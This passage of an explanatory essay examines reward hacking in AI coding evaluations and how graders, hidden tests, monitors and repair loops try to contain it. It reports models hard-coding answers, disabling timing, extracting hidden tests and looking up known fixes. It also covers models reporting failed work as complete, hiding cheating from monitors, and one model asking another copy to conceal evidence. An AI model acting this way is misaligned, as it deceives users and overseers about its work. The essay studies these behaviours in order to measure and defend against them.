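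Models cheated more when they could resubmit after a failure. Their average pass rate rose from 33% to 38% on the contradictory tasks, and from 80% to 83% on the original ones.

These results show what the models would do in a contrived situation, and small changes to it greatly changed how often they cheated. On short programming puzzles with one wrong test, GPT-5 cheated only 2.9% of the time. On puzzles with contradictory tests, it cheated between 1% and 92% of the time, depending on how the instructions were worded.

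Impossible tests also occur by accident. Gabor and colleagues gave three commercial coding agents 154 contest problems, with most of the tests in a folder that the agents could read and edit. Nine of the problems had faulty tests. One asked for any pair of numbers that met certain conditions, but for one input the tests accepted only one valid pair, 20250126 and 1. On these nine problems, OpenAI's agent wrote expected answers directly into its code four times, Anthropic's three times and Google's twice. On the other 145, they did so in 0.7%, 2.1% and 0% of cases, respectively. Nine problems is a small sample, but the difference is large for all three agents.

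### Tasks with an honest solution

Models also cheat when they could do the task properly. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, from June 2025, is an early record of this. In one task, OpenAI's o3 model had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Its program searched the scoring software for the correct answer, which had already been calculated, and returned it. The program also disabled part of the timing, so it seemed to take almost no time.

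When METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan to cheat was what the user intended, it answered "no" every time. On another task, o3 planned to cheat in 80% of runs, and adding "Please do not cheat" to the prompt did not change that rate. The rate rose to 95% when the prompt asked o3 to use only methods the task's designer had probably intended, though with 20 runs for each wording, the increase may be due to chance. METR knew of only one case of similar cheating among the people who had tried its tasks, although those people were paid more for better scores.

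Across METR's main set of software tasks, o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs. On a smaller set of AI research tasks, it cheated more than 43 times as often. METR suggests this may be because the model could read the whole scoring program on those tasks, or because they were harder.

Thaman gave 13 models office-like jobs such as cleaning data and searching logs. Every job could be done honestly but also had shortcuts, as in many real workplaces. In one job, the model had to prepare data, train a small prediction program on it and report the program's accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the submission checker and saw that it checked only for three numbers and a file with the right name. The model then made up three plausible numbers and submitted an empty file. Shortcut rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for R1-Zero.

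A larger source of false passes on public benchmarks is that the answers are online. Cursor, which makes programming tools, had an AI auditor read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of tasks. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that in 63% of the successful attempts, the model retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. It found the fix on the web in 57% of all attempts and in the project's own history in 9%.

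Cursor then removed the history and blocked most internet access, and the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. If 63% of the original successes were lookups, the model had solved only about 32% of the tasks without one. Since it solved 73% with these restrictions, it could apparently have solved about three quarters of the tasks it looked up. The 14-point fall is therefore a better estimate than the 63% of how much the lookups inflated the score. The audit also shows that the model often looked for the answer even when it did not need to.

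Blocking a model's internet access does not remove answers it has already learned. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem description, for some tasks. The models had evidently seen this material in training.

In 2026, cheating became common enough to make some measurements unusable. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In some runs, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated by using its intermediate submissions to extract information about the hidden tests. In June, METR (2026) estimated the model's time horizon at about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Excluding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with a margin of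 error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of these figures reliable.

METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at tasks in an early version of a benchmark called MirrorCode, according to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026). The model tried various elaborate ways to get the grading criteria out of the testing software. The 80% figure includes attempts to cheat that failed, while Cursor's 63% is a share of successes and the *ImpossibleBench* rates come from tasks with no honest solution. None of these rates measures how often an ordinary user will get a false pass.

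### Harder tasks and more capable models

AI systems usually cheat more on harder tasks. Thaman made a harder version of each task, with more data, tighter limits and extra hidden checks, but left the same shortcuts available. An honest solution typically took 23 steps instead of 12. All 13 models took shortcuts more often on the harder versions. The rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, although a change as small as the second could be chance in a single model. When Thaman joined tasks into chains, the rate jumped at the fifth task, the first whose result the model could not check itself.

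Zhong and colleagues found the opposite. Models cheated more often on the impossible version of a task when the original was easier. The two results are consistent if cheating depends on how much work the shortcut takes compared with the honest route. Thaman made the honest route longer and left the shortcuts unchanged. *ImpossibleBench* had no honest route, so a harder task only gave the model more code to understand before it could cheat.

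The evidence on whether more capable models cheat more is mixed. Several studies have looked:

- Jain found that blocking lookups on SWE-bench Pro cost Claude Opus 4.6 less than 1 point and the newer Opus 4.8 about 14. OpenAI's models showed no such increase.
- Zhong and colleagues found more cheating in more capable models generally, but less in newer Claude models than in an older one.
- Gabor and colleagues found no significant trend over time, and a decline among Anthropic's reasoning models.
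- Rogero notes that SpecBench, a benchmark of long programming projects, found less cheating in more capable models.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that all five models tested tried to break the rules in tests of hacking ability, with no clear link between cheating and capability. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates in 475 runs per model: 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. AISI concludes that the details of a model's training matter a great deal, not just its capability.

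A more capable model can find shortcuts that a weaker one would miss, but it can also do more tasks without them, so it would be surprising if the trend were simple. When p = 0.6 and f = 0.3, 83% of passed work is correct. If the model improves until p is 0.9, this rises to 97%, with wrong work still passing as often as before. Better models can therefore produce fewer false passes on a fixed benchmark even if they are just as likely to cheat when stuck. Gabor and colleagues say their own results may mean only that cheating has moved to harder tasks. People also give better models harder work, which lowers p again.

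### Whether cheating is easier to notice in checkable work

Defenders of checkable work can reply that all this evidence exists because the work was checkable. Researchers could alter a test so that a model could pass only without doing the task, or block the internet and see how far the score fell, and nobody can do the same for strategic advice. In 2025, METR found that most of the cheating it saw was easy to spot, because the models described what they were doing and programs that didn't work usually failed in obvious ways.

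When work is harder to check, a model can also learn to produce what the grader scores highly instead of what the user wants. OpenAI wanted one version of ChatGPT to have a "nerdy" personality and trained a network to score how well responses fitted it. Rogero recounts that the network gave higher scores to text that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The models learned to mention them, and the habit spread as later models trained on the results. People noticed because goblins are conspicuous. They might not have noticed if the network had given higher scores to slightly overconfident advice, and there would have been no test to reveal the problem.

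Cheating on checkable work can be hard to detect. When Zhong and colleagues asked AI models to find cheating in transcripts, the models caught 86% to 89% of it on short puzzles, but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench tasks, where the code spans many files.

In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 had to make a piece of web software use the new names of some database settings instead of the outdated ones. The altered test required the old name to take priority when both were present. The model wrote code that did this, the reverse of what the task asked, with the explanation that it kept the software compatible with older programs. Claude Opus 4, acting as the monitor, accepted the explanation and did not flag the code. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether Opus 4.1 had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task.

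Asking models whether they cheated is unreliable. In AISI's tests, models did not consistently admit to cheating, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. In Thaman's tests, models explicitly justified 72% of their shortcuts in their reasoning, usually as more efficient. A monitor reading only the reasoning would miss the other 28%.

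Cheating is also harder for a customer to notice than it was for the researchers, who had full transcripts, known answers and time to rerun the tasks. A customer who receives only a program and a report that all tests passed can easily notice cheating only if the program soon fails in an obvious way.

METR found the open cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol partly reassuring, because if OpenAI could detect this, it would probably also detect more dangerous tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. But METR says it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. In one kind of incident OpenAI shared, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR says the usual pre-release tests cannot show whether a model has stopped cheating or become better at hiding it, because this would take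 deep access to the company's internal systems.

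## Repairing tests and graders, and how long repairs hold

A shop whose ten sample orders let a bad pricing function through can add tests, hide some of them from the AI, run them where the AI cannot interfere, or review what the AI did. The AI's developers can also change how they train it. Most of these repairs reduce false passes, some of them greatly, but none prevents every kind.

### Adding tests and hiding them

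Gabor and colleagues hid up to ten tests for each contest problem without telling the coding agents. On problems with sound tests, no program that had copied the expected answers also passed the hidden tests. But three programs that guessed the answers to some cases did pass, because the hidden tests came from the same collection as the visible ones and had the same gaps.

GPT-5, used as a judge, was better at spotting cheating. It saw only the problem and the final program, and on those problems it caught all the known cases and raised one false alarm. The researchers concluded that hidden tests added little to such a judge, but they had only 12 confirmed cases and mostly reviewed programs that one of their methods had already flagged.

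Hidden tests still catch honest mistakes, which this judge doesn't look for. Fourteen programs passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one, and four of these were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case. The judge correctly didn't flag those four as cheating, but they still wouldn't have worked for a customer.

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, found that training a small model against better tests improved its programming little if at all. Zhang preregistered the main analyses, fixing them before collecting the data. Two copies of the model trained on the same 250 programming tasks. One copy got its reward from the original tests, about three per task, and the other from a different set of about 105 per task. After 400 steps, the second copy solved 0.2 percentage points more of a set of new tasks, averaged over five repetitions. The upper limit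 on its advantage was 0.75 points, and Zhang had decided in advance that anything up to 1.5 points would count as negligible.

The original tests inflated the first copy's score by about 8 points, and about half of the passes that the larger test set would have rejected were wrong code. But the model had written the same wrong programs before training, and they did not become more common. Two other small models gave similar results. All three wrote short functions and had no test files to edit or published fixes to look up, so the study is weak evidence about larger models that can do both.

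Zhang also found a way to predict which tasks would produce false passes that takes little compute. Before training, the model wrote 16 programs for each task, and Zhang counted those that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. The tasks with the most such programs usually produced the most false passes in training.

### Moving the grader out of reach

More tests don't help if the AI can tamper with them. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, tried a repair that starts by isolating the grader. The AI works in one sandbox, and only its output files go to a second sandbox, where the tests run.

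Isolation does not stop all cheating, because a submitted file can interfere with the tests. The researchers therefore added a loop in which one AI attacks the grader and another repairs it. The system accepts a repair only if known good solutions still pass and a fresh attempt at the task can still succeed.

In one task, the AI had to fix a bug in an astronomy library. The attacker first submitted its own tests in place of the real ones, so the repairer stopped accepting test files. The attacker then disabled the function that compared answers. The repairer wrote a new one, and the attacker overwrote it. The attacker later made up answers, skipped tests and ended the program early, and the repairer responded to each attack with another repair. Claude Opus 5 then attacked the final version three times and failed each time.

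The table shows how often Opus 5's attacks succeeded on 102 tasks from Terminal Bench, a set of tasks that an AI does by typing commands.

| What the attacker had | Original grader | Isolated grader | After up to 15 rounds of repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the task | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Published tricks | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| The grader's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

Honest attempts passed almost as often as before (91.2%, compared with 93.1%). The researchers had told Opus 5 to cheat, so the table does not show how often it would cheat in ordinary use.

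Even a 12.1% success rate for cheating could cause trouble in training. If a model tried to cheat in 1% of its attempts, a run as long as DeepSeek's, with 5.3 million attempts, would reward about 6,400 false passes, not counting any increase as the model learned from them.

### Removing bad tasks

Some tasks have tests that no program can pass without cheating. *The Verification Horizon* describes an AI judge that the Qwen team built to find such tasks. The judge explores the code and tests to assess whether the instructions are clear and the tests match them. Some instructions referred to private Slack discussions, and some tests required the program to reproduce a typo.

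*The Verification Horizon* reports that, compared with human labels, the judge scored about 0.91 at assessing clarity and about 0.81 at matching tests to instructions, where 1 is perfect. Tasks that a model never solved were much more likely to be bad. Training on the filtered tasks improved results on two benchmarks and made little difference on a third.

Removing every task on which a model seems to have cheated is much less effective. Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) tried this at Tencent in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* and lost 251 of their 256 tasks within 55 training steps, partly because of false alarms. A detector that wrongly flags 1.5% of good solutions has about a one-in-five chance of flagging at least one in a group of sixteen. Over the whole run, 44.6% of attempts passed by cheating, compared with 36.9% when the team did nothing.

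### Reviewing how the model reached its answer

Even when the grader is isolated and the task is fair, a model can look up a published fix. To discourage this, the Qwen team added a monitor that examined the commands, web requests and files in each attempt. If the monitor found a suspicious pattern, such as a search for the original fix, it reduced the reward. An AI reviewer regularly looked for new tricks and added them to the monitor's list of suspicious patterns.

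The team then tested the model on three versions of SWE-bench. *The Verification Horizon* reports that with the monitor in training, the average share of attempts that passed with a flagged shortcut fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the share that passed without one rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. Flagged passes fell from 42% of all passes to about 1%.

The same monitor set the penalties and counted the cheating, so it would have counted any trick it could not recognise as a clean pass. The rise in clean passes probably also overstates the gain in skill, because the unmonitored model may have been able to solve some of the tasks where it took a shortcut, as Opus 4.8 apparently could when Cursor blocked its lookups.

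In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small model on coding tasks in which it could overwrite the function that ran the tests. They had an independent record of which attempts were cheating. An AI judge penalised suspected cheating, but most runs still ended with the model cheating.

The judge's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it would work. A simulated monitor that made random mistakes 30% of the time worked at least as well as real monitors that had started out at least as accurate. A model can learn to exploit what a particular judge tends to overlook, but not random mistakes. With the judge in place, the share of cheating answers that came with an explanation after the code rose from 5% to 29%, and the judge was slightly more likely to miss these. Penalising visible signs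 of cheating can also teach a model to hide them. When Lu and colleagues used a judge that read the model's reasoning, open admissions of tampering fell more than fourfold while the cheating continued.

Changing what the judge sees sometimes helps. The Qwen team first used AI judges that assessed web pages from screenshots, with or without the code, and its models learned to write ever longer code to raise their scores. The team then built a judge that clicked through each page in a browser and scored recordings of what happened. The code stopped growing, and the pages scored better on the test tasks.

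### Patching loopholes during training

The Tencent team's main method repaired the tests during training instead of penalising the model. If a program passed but appeared to have cheated, the model kept the reward, and another AI wrote a repair for that task. The system adopted the repair only if the task description stayed the same, the cheat now failed and known good solutions still passed.

With no countermeasure, 36.9% of attempts over the run passed by cheating. When the system also applied each repair to similar tasks, that share fell to 0.06%. The model also became more skilful. Given eight tries at each of 120 new tasks, it legitimately solved 46.7%, compared with 21.7% without repairs.

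Lu and colleagues' 20 training runs covered all the methods they compared, so each figure appears to come from a single run. They had also started by training the model on 3,000 examples of cheating. Penalties based on the same detector reduced cheating almost as much as repairs did, to 0.14%, but the choice between them made more difference to skill. The model trained with penalties solved 38.3% of the new tasks, partly because it also lost its reward for honest programs that ran slowly.

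Repairs worked much less well when they came late. In one run, the team started repairs after the model had learned to cheat. Cheating on the training tasks fell from 88.3% to zero within two steps, but the model still cheated in 85.7% of attempts on new tasks with unrepaired tests.

The team also studied tasks where the model could not change the tests, but each task had only two or three. One task's tests covered only the numbers 3 and 7, for which the answer is 1. The model wrote a program that returned 1 for every number of the form 2^k − 1, which is wrong for 15. To catch such errors, the system ran several passing programs on new inputs and added tests where their outputs differed. False passes fell from 22.3% to 2.1%. This method is less likely to expose a mistake that all the programs share.

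### Replacing tests with a program verifier

A program verifier checks formal proofs about software, so it covers the inputs that test cases miss. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used one to set the reward. The verifier divides the proof into smaller conditions, such as that the program never reads past the end of a list, and reports which ones it could not prove. The model earned up to 1 point for the share of conditions it met and 2 more for a complete proof. It lost 1 point for changing the specification and 3 for assuming something it was supposed to prove, so these tricks always scored worse than an honest partial proof.

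The researchers tried this on real bugs in Python projects. For each bug, the model had to write and prove a separate, smaller program that represented how the repaired software should behave. Training raised the share of new programs the model could prove from 56.3% to 100%. When it also had to repair the software itself, the share of bugs it fixed, measured by each project's own hidden tests, rose from 59.6% to 72.5%.

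The proofs covered the smaller programs but not the repairs, and 27.5% of the bugs remained unfixed. The specifications were also long, with a median of 117 lines, and a mistake in one could produce a false pass that the verifier would not catch.

### Inoculation prompting

Developers can also accept that some cheating will be rewarded and try to limit what else the model learns from it. Models that learn to cheat on code can become more willing to deceive people or sabotage work in other settings. With inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable on these tasks. They hope the model will connect cheating with having permission, and not with breaking rules in general.

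This does not reduce false passes during training. Particle News reports that in Anthropic's original experiment, the note reduced wider misbehaviour by roughly 75–90%, but the model still cheated more than 99% of the time. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) found a similar effect in another model, with five training runs for each condition. The models trained with the note learned to cheat, but they did about as well as models that had never learned to cheat on tests of misbehaviour such as blackmail and framing a colleague. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models cheated on nearly every attempt with a note and almost never after the researchers removed it.

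The method has not always worked. Jose and Stastny mention another attempt to repeat Anthropic's experiment that found no measurable benefit. They also tried to teach a model the same message in advance, through about 56,000 invented documents. The model then spoke favourably of cheating, but once it had learned to cheat, it behaved worse than a model that had received neither the documents nor the note.

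*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that the misbehaviour could return when a later prompt resembled the note, even if that prompt said the opposite of the note. The models were trained on example answers rather than by reinforcement learning. The problem was smaller, but still present, when the examples came from the model itself or included reasoning. A user who tells a coding agent that its only goal is to pass the tests may therefore recreate the conditions in which the agent learned to cheat.

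Users can instead tell a model not to cheat. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) report in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* that forbidding particular exploits, or giving the model a way to abandon the task, substantially reduced cheating but did not end it.

### Whether checkers can keep pace

The Qwen team concludes in *The Verification Horizon* that no fixed reward can stay effective as models improve, so developers must keep improving their checkers. The team argues that a test or judge captures only part of what the user wants, and that a model under training will find and exploit the difference. The team had to keep adding new tricks to its own monitor.

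This claim is too broad. It fits checkers that only approximate what the user wants, which include most test suites and AI judges. Freivalds' check, by contrast, has not changed since 1977, and a more capable worker has no better chance of getting a wrong matrix product past it as long as the coin tosses stay secret. Lean's kernel did need repairs after AI systems helped people find bugs, but the logical rules it implements did not change.

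How long repairs hold depends a lot on whether AI helps people build tests and graders as much as it helps models fool them. Training gives a model millions of attempts to find a gap in the grader. A defender can read the grader's code, search it for gaps for as long as the budget allows before training starts, and keep every repair.

The experiment by Zeng and colleagues is encouraging because the model that repaired the graders, GPT-5.6 Luna, was weaker than the models that later attacked them. But Luna had a large advantage because it could read the graders' code. If Luna had lacked that access, Opus 5 would have succeeded in 91.2% of attacks on the repaired graders when it could read their code, instead of 63.1%. Later rounds of repair also helped less, with the first two reducing this success rate by 19 points and the last five by only 4.

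Repairs are more effective when many tasks share a grader. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier version of its method reduced the success rate of published tricks from 62% to 0% on KernelBench, a set of tasks about writing fast programs for graphics chips. All those tasks used the same grader, so one repair could protect them all. On Terminal Bench, where each task has its own tests, the rate fell only from 50% to 39%. Even after the later method's repairs, Opus 5 succeeded in 81.1% of attacks on KernelBench when it could read the grader.

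Better AI judges also help. Wong and colleagues found that more capable judges lost less accuracy during training. In another of their tasks, a model learned to fill biographies with invented facts, and the first judge they tried did not prevent this. A more capable judge, set to flag problems more readily and combined with easier tasks, reduced the rate of invented facts by 86 percentage points. But a model could also learn tricks that worked on judges it had not been trained against. In the coding task, training against one judge reduced the accuracy of three others by 30% to 34%.

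In that study, the judges were far larger than the 4-billion-parameter model they monitored, and the Tencent team used a 32-billion-parameter model to repair tests for a model that also had 4 billion parameters. A leading developer has no larger model to check its largest one. Anthropic, which has experience training some of the most capable models, says that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance, though this is its judgement rather than a measured result.

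Researchers could get better evidence by repeating the contest between attackers and defenders with each new generation of models. Both sides would have the newest models and the same budget, and the tasks would get harder as the models improved. Checkers would be keeping pace if the share of successful attacks stayed level or fell, and falling behind if it rose or if holding it down took a growing share of the cost of training.

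People would have to count false passes without relying on the checker. They could mix in impossible tasks like those in *ImpossibleBench*, provided the models cannot tell which ones they are. To test an AI judge of research or advice, people could plant errors in the work and count how many the judge finds, but this would cover only the kinds of errors they already know how to plant.

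## Large software built from steps that each pass

The argument's fifth premise is that checking each piece of a large program is enough to check the whole. This can fail because small errors add up. If one in a hundred of the repairs that pass a test suite is wrong, the suite may be good enough for fixing a single bug, but a large program contains thousands of pieces of work. Parts that are each correct can also conflict when combined, and some requirements apply only to the program as a whole.

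### How small errors add up

Suppose an AI builds a program in 100 steps, and each step that passes its tests has a 99% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the chance that every step is right is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 37\%$$

If each step has a 99.9% chance of being correct, the chance that all 100 are correct rises to 90%, but it falls back to 37% in a project of 1,000 steps. In the earlier example of a fairly good test suite, 97% of the work that passed was correct. At that rate, 100 steps would all be correct less than 5% of the time.

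Real errors are not independent. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) gave nine AI models 69 programming projects, each a chain of 5 to 15 requests. One project asks the AI to write a program that runs Lua 5.1 code, then upgrade it through four later versions of the language. The AI has at least two hours for each request and starts from its earlier code. Tests, mostly hidden from the AI, then grade each step.

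The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 56.8% of the steps but completed whole projects in 18.5% of its attempts. On 38 of the projects, every model failed all four of its tries. Across all the models, a step succeeded 70.2% of the time after a pass and 14.1% of the time after a failure.

Opus 5.5's failures were concentrated in certain projects, so it finished many more projects than it would have if each step had an independent 56.8% chance of passing. In that case, it would have completed about 1% of projects with eight steps, the median length.

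Some projects are harder than others, so these figures don't show how much an early mistake damaged later steps. To measure this, the researchers would have to start each step from a correct solution to the earlier ones, which they have not yet done. The pass mark was also high. In 18 of the projects, the AI had to make code run faster than the benchmark's own solution, and 88% of the failed steps in those projects gave correct output but were too slow.

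*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared isolated tasks with continuous work, using 98 tasks from the history of seven open-source projects. Scores fell from above 80% on isolated tasks to at most 38% when the models had to keep building on their own code. The models kept adding features at a steady rate, but they also broke things that had worked, and the faults they left spread to later tasks. The best of those models, Claude Opus 4.6, is several versions old.

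### Two functions that pass their tests and fail together

Suppose a delivery drone may drop its parcel only when it is less than 20 feet above the ground. One programmer writes a function called `height`, which turns a sensor reading into a height in metres. Another writes `can_release`, which takes a height in feet and returns "yes" if it is below 20.

The tests for `height` check that it returns 3, 18 and 50 for three known sensor readings. The tests for `can_release` check that it returns "yes" for 10 and 19, and "no" for 21 and 100. Both functions pass their tests and do exactly what their programmers intended, and somebody then connects them.

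| True height | `height` returns | `can_release` returns | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 metres (10 feet) | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| 18 metres (59 feet) | 18 | Yes | No |
| 50 metres (164 feet) | 50 | No | No |

The drone drops the parcel from 18 metres, the height of a six-storey building. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 to the same kind of mistake, when one program gave thruster figures in imperial units and another read them as metric.

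An end-to-end test runs the whole program instead of one part. Here, it would place a simulated drone at some height and check whether the parcel falls. At 18 metres the test fails and exposes the mismatch, but at 3 or 50 metres it passes because the drone happens to make the right decision. Only heights between about 6 and 20 metres reveal the mistake, so a tester who tried only "just above the ground" and "high in the air" would miss it. Even testing every height would not show what happens when a dog is under the drone, unless somebody had thought to simulate one.

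The number of pairs of parts to check for clashes also grows faster than the program. Ten parts form 45 pairs, and 100 parts form 4,950.

### Testing features one at a time

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) measured how often AI-built software fails when its features have to work together. They gave coding agents 30 projects, from a program that reads a common data format (about 1,500 lines of code) to the core of an operating system (about 110,000). The agents could run visible tests, each covering one feature. Hidden tests then combined the features but required nothing beyond the written specification. In one database project, separate visible tests check that the program can join two tables, group the rows and filter the groups, and a hidden test does all three in one query.

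The agents passed nearly all the visible tests on every project, but their results on the hidden tests varied widely. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. The agent had written separate code for each feature, and the grouping code could not find columns that the joining code had added.

The gap between visible and hidden scores tended to be larger in bigger projects. The 90th-percentile gap rose by about 27 percentage points with every tenfold increase in code. The largest gap was 21 points in projects under 10,000 lines and 100 points in those over 25,000. But size explained only about a fifth of the variation, and more capable models had smaller gaps.

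Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which is too broad. They did find a few deliberate cheats. One agent's "compiler", which should have translated code for the computer to run, instead looked up stored outputs for the visible test programs in a 2,900-line table, and it passed none of the hidden tests. Much more often, the agents had built parts that didn't fit together or had missed unusual cases. An honest programmer would also do worse on the hidden tests if the features were hard to combine.

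Adding visible tests of combined features had mixed results. In the database project, the average gap fell from 35 points to 9, though these figures are rough because there were only 11 hidden tests. In the compiler project it rose by 25 points, and in several others it barely changed. Such tests can show an agent what it has overlooked, but they don't help much if it can't make the features work together.

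A 186,000-line C compiler did considerably better. Claude Opus 4.6 had written it under continuous human supervision, using a public collection of more than 900 test programs. When Zhao and colleagues ran the compiler on their own hidden tests, it passed over 97% of the valid programs that combined features. But it also accepted programs that a C compiler should reject, such as one that gives three numbers to a function that takes two. The public collection contained only valid programs, so testing with it could not have revealed this.

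### Requirements that belong to no part

Suppose a website lets anyone logged in change the account's email address, and lets anyone who has forgotten a password reset it through that address. Both features work as specified. But a thief who gets hold of an unlocked phone for a minute can change the address, reset the password and keep the account. Testing each feature against its own specification won't reveal this flaw, because security is a requirement of the whole website.

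Code can also produce the right output and still be harder to maintain. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which the AI had to send all of a program's warnings through one new function. When a warning ran to several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the function and printed the rest directly. Users would see the same text either way, but if somebody later changes the function so that warnings go to a file, only the first line of a multi-line warning will go there.

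METR has twice checked whether AI-written code that passes tests is also good enough to merge into a project. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests in 38% of its attempts at 18 tasks from two mature projects. METR staff read 15 of the attempts and found none ready to merge. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests, and the staff estimated that those four needed another 26 minutes of work on average, often to add tests or documentation.

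That result is now mainly of historical interest, because METR's 2026 study was larger and used the projects' own maintainers. It found that maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written repairs that passed the tests. Four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written repairs, most of which had passed the tests, and 47 human repairs that the projects had accepted years earlier, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They approved only 68% of the human repairs, and METR adjusted its figure of about half for this inconsistency.

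Some of the rejected AI repairs failed to fix the bug or broke something else in the program. The AI had no chance to respond to comments, a chance human authors usually get. The study doesn't show how today's models do on large projects, because the newest model it tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tasks were small, with human repairs averaging about 17 lines.

FrontierCode applies a similar standard to newer models. For each of 150 tasks, open-source maintainers wrote tests and a list of requirements, including limits on how much of the program the AI may change. A solution that fails any essential requirement scores zero. In June, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks. Cognition, which made the benchmark, sells a coding agent. It designed the tasks to be difficult, so these scores don't show how often AI's work on everyday tasks is fit to merge.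 According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, Cognition has since moved its public leaderboard to version 2.0.

### When code arrives faster than people can read it

A maintainer can catch a badly designed change only by reading it, and people are reading less of what AI writes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling accepted changes per engineer within a year. By April 2026 the company was close to that goal and labelled about 90% of changes as AI-written. Each reviewer was handling about twice as many changes as before, automated reviewers covered more changes than people did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment.

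The rates of reversed changes and of fixes after merging both stayed flat. This is good evidence that quality doesn't collapse when people read less. But with twice as many changes, a flat rate means about twice as many reversals. Developers also reverse only the changes whose faults they notice, and a security hole or a tangled design can go unnoticed for much longer than ten months.

The research group Epoch AI examined 7,524 accepted changes to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, from April 2025 to June 2026. It asked AI models to estimate how long each change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. On a small but growing share of working days, one contributor's output would have taken such an engineer more than 24 hours. If reading code takes a fifth as long as writing it unaided, somebody else would need nearly five hours to review that day's output.

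Open-source projects in AI research show a similar decline in attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that human reviewers are leaving fewer comments per thousand lines of code. Among contributors who submit unusually many changes, the share of changes that another person formally reviewed fell below 30%. AI-written changes overall were also less likely to get a human review, but that difference disappeared when the analysis weighted results by contributor, so it may have more to do with who submits the changes than with whether AI wrote them.

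Reviewers are also changing what they look for. Newman, Bird and colleagues surveyed developers at a large multinational company in the summer of 2026 for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026). In the survey, 71% agreed that their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level concerns, such as a change's design and purpose, and 14% disagreed. Some interviewees welcomed this because AI now clears up small mistakes before they see the code. But developers who used AI to help them review did not report less difficulty keeping up.

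A reviewer who can't read everything has to rely on samples and summaries. A random sample is good at finding common faults but often misses rare ones. If 10% of 2,000 changes are flawed, a reviewer who carefully reads 100 of them at random is almost certain to find a flaw. If only one change is flawed, perhaps because an AI hid something there, the chance of finding it is 5%.

A different weakness of summaries is that the AI that did the work often writes them. Zeng, Liu and Lin examined a sample of the final reports in their experiment and found that in 52% of failed steps, the AI had reported the work as complete and mentioned no problem. Steps with such reports still failed 57% of the time, not much better than the 65% failure rate for all steps. Opus 5.5's reports were more informative, since its steps failed 26% of the time when it reported no problem and 43% of the time overall. A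 manager who relied on them would still have accepted a lot of broken work.

### Contracts and proofs that compose

People already rely on enormous programs that nobody has read in full. Engineers make this possible by checking how the parts connect as well as the parts themselves. A function's contract specifies what the function needs and what it guarantees. If the contract for `height` guaranteed metres and the contract for `can_release` required feet, a tool that compares contracts would block the connection, and the drone would never fly with the mistake. Many programming languages can catch this kind of mistake by treating metres and feet as different types of data. Integration tests, which run several parts together, can catch some of what the contracts leave out.

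Proofs go further. In 1969 the computer scientist Tony Hoare published a way of writing contracts in which {P} A {Q} means that if P is true before program A runs, Q is true when it finishes. Two such contracts combine by a simple rule:

$$\{P\}\,A\,\{Q\} \ \text{ and } \ \{Q\}\,B\,\{R\} \quad \Rightarrow \quad \{P\}\,A;B\,\{R\}$$

Here A;B means running A and then B. If A guarantees exactly what B needs, the combined program has its own contract, and an engineer can join it to the next part in the same way. The 37% calculation doesn't apply, because joining a hundred proved parts this way produces a proved program. The remaining risk is a fault in the proof checker or in the whole program's contract.

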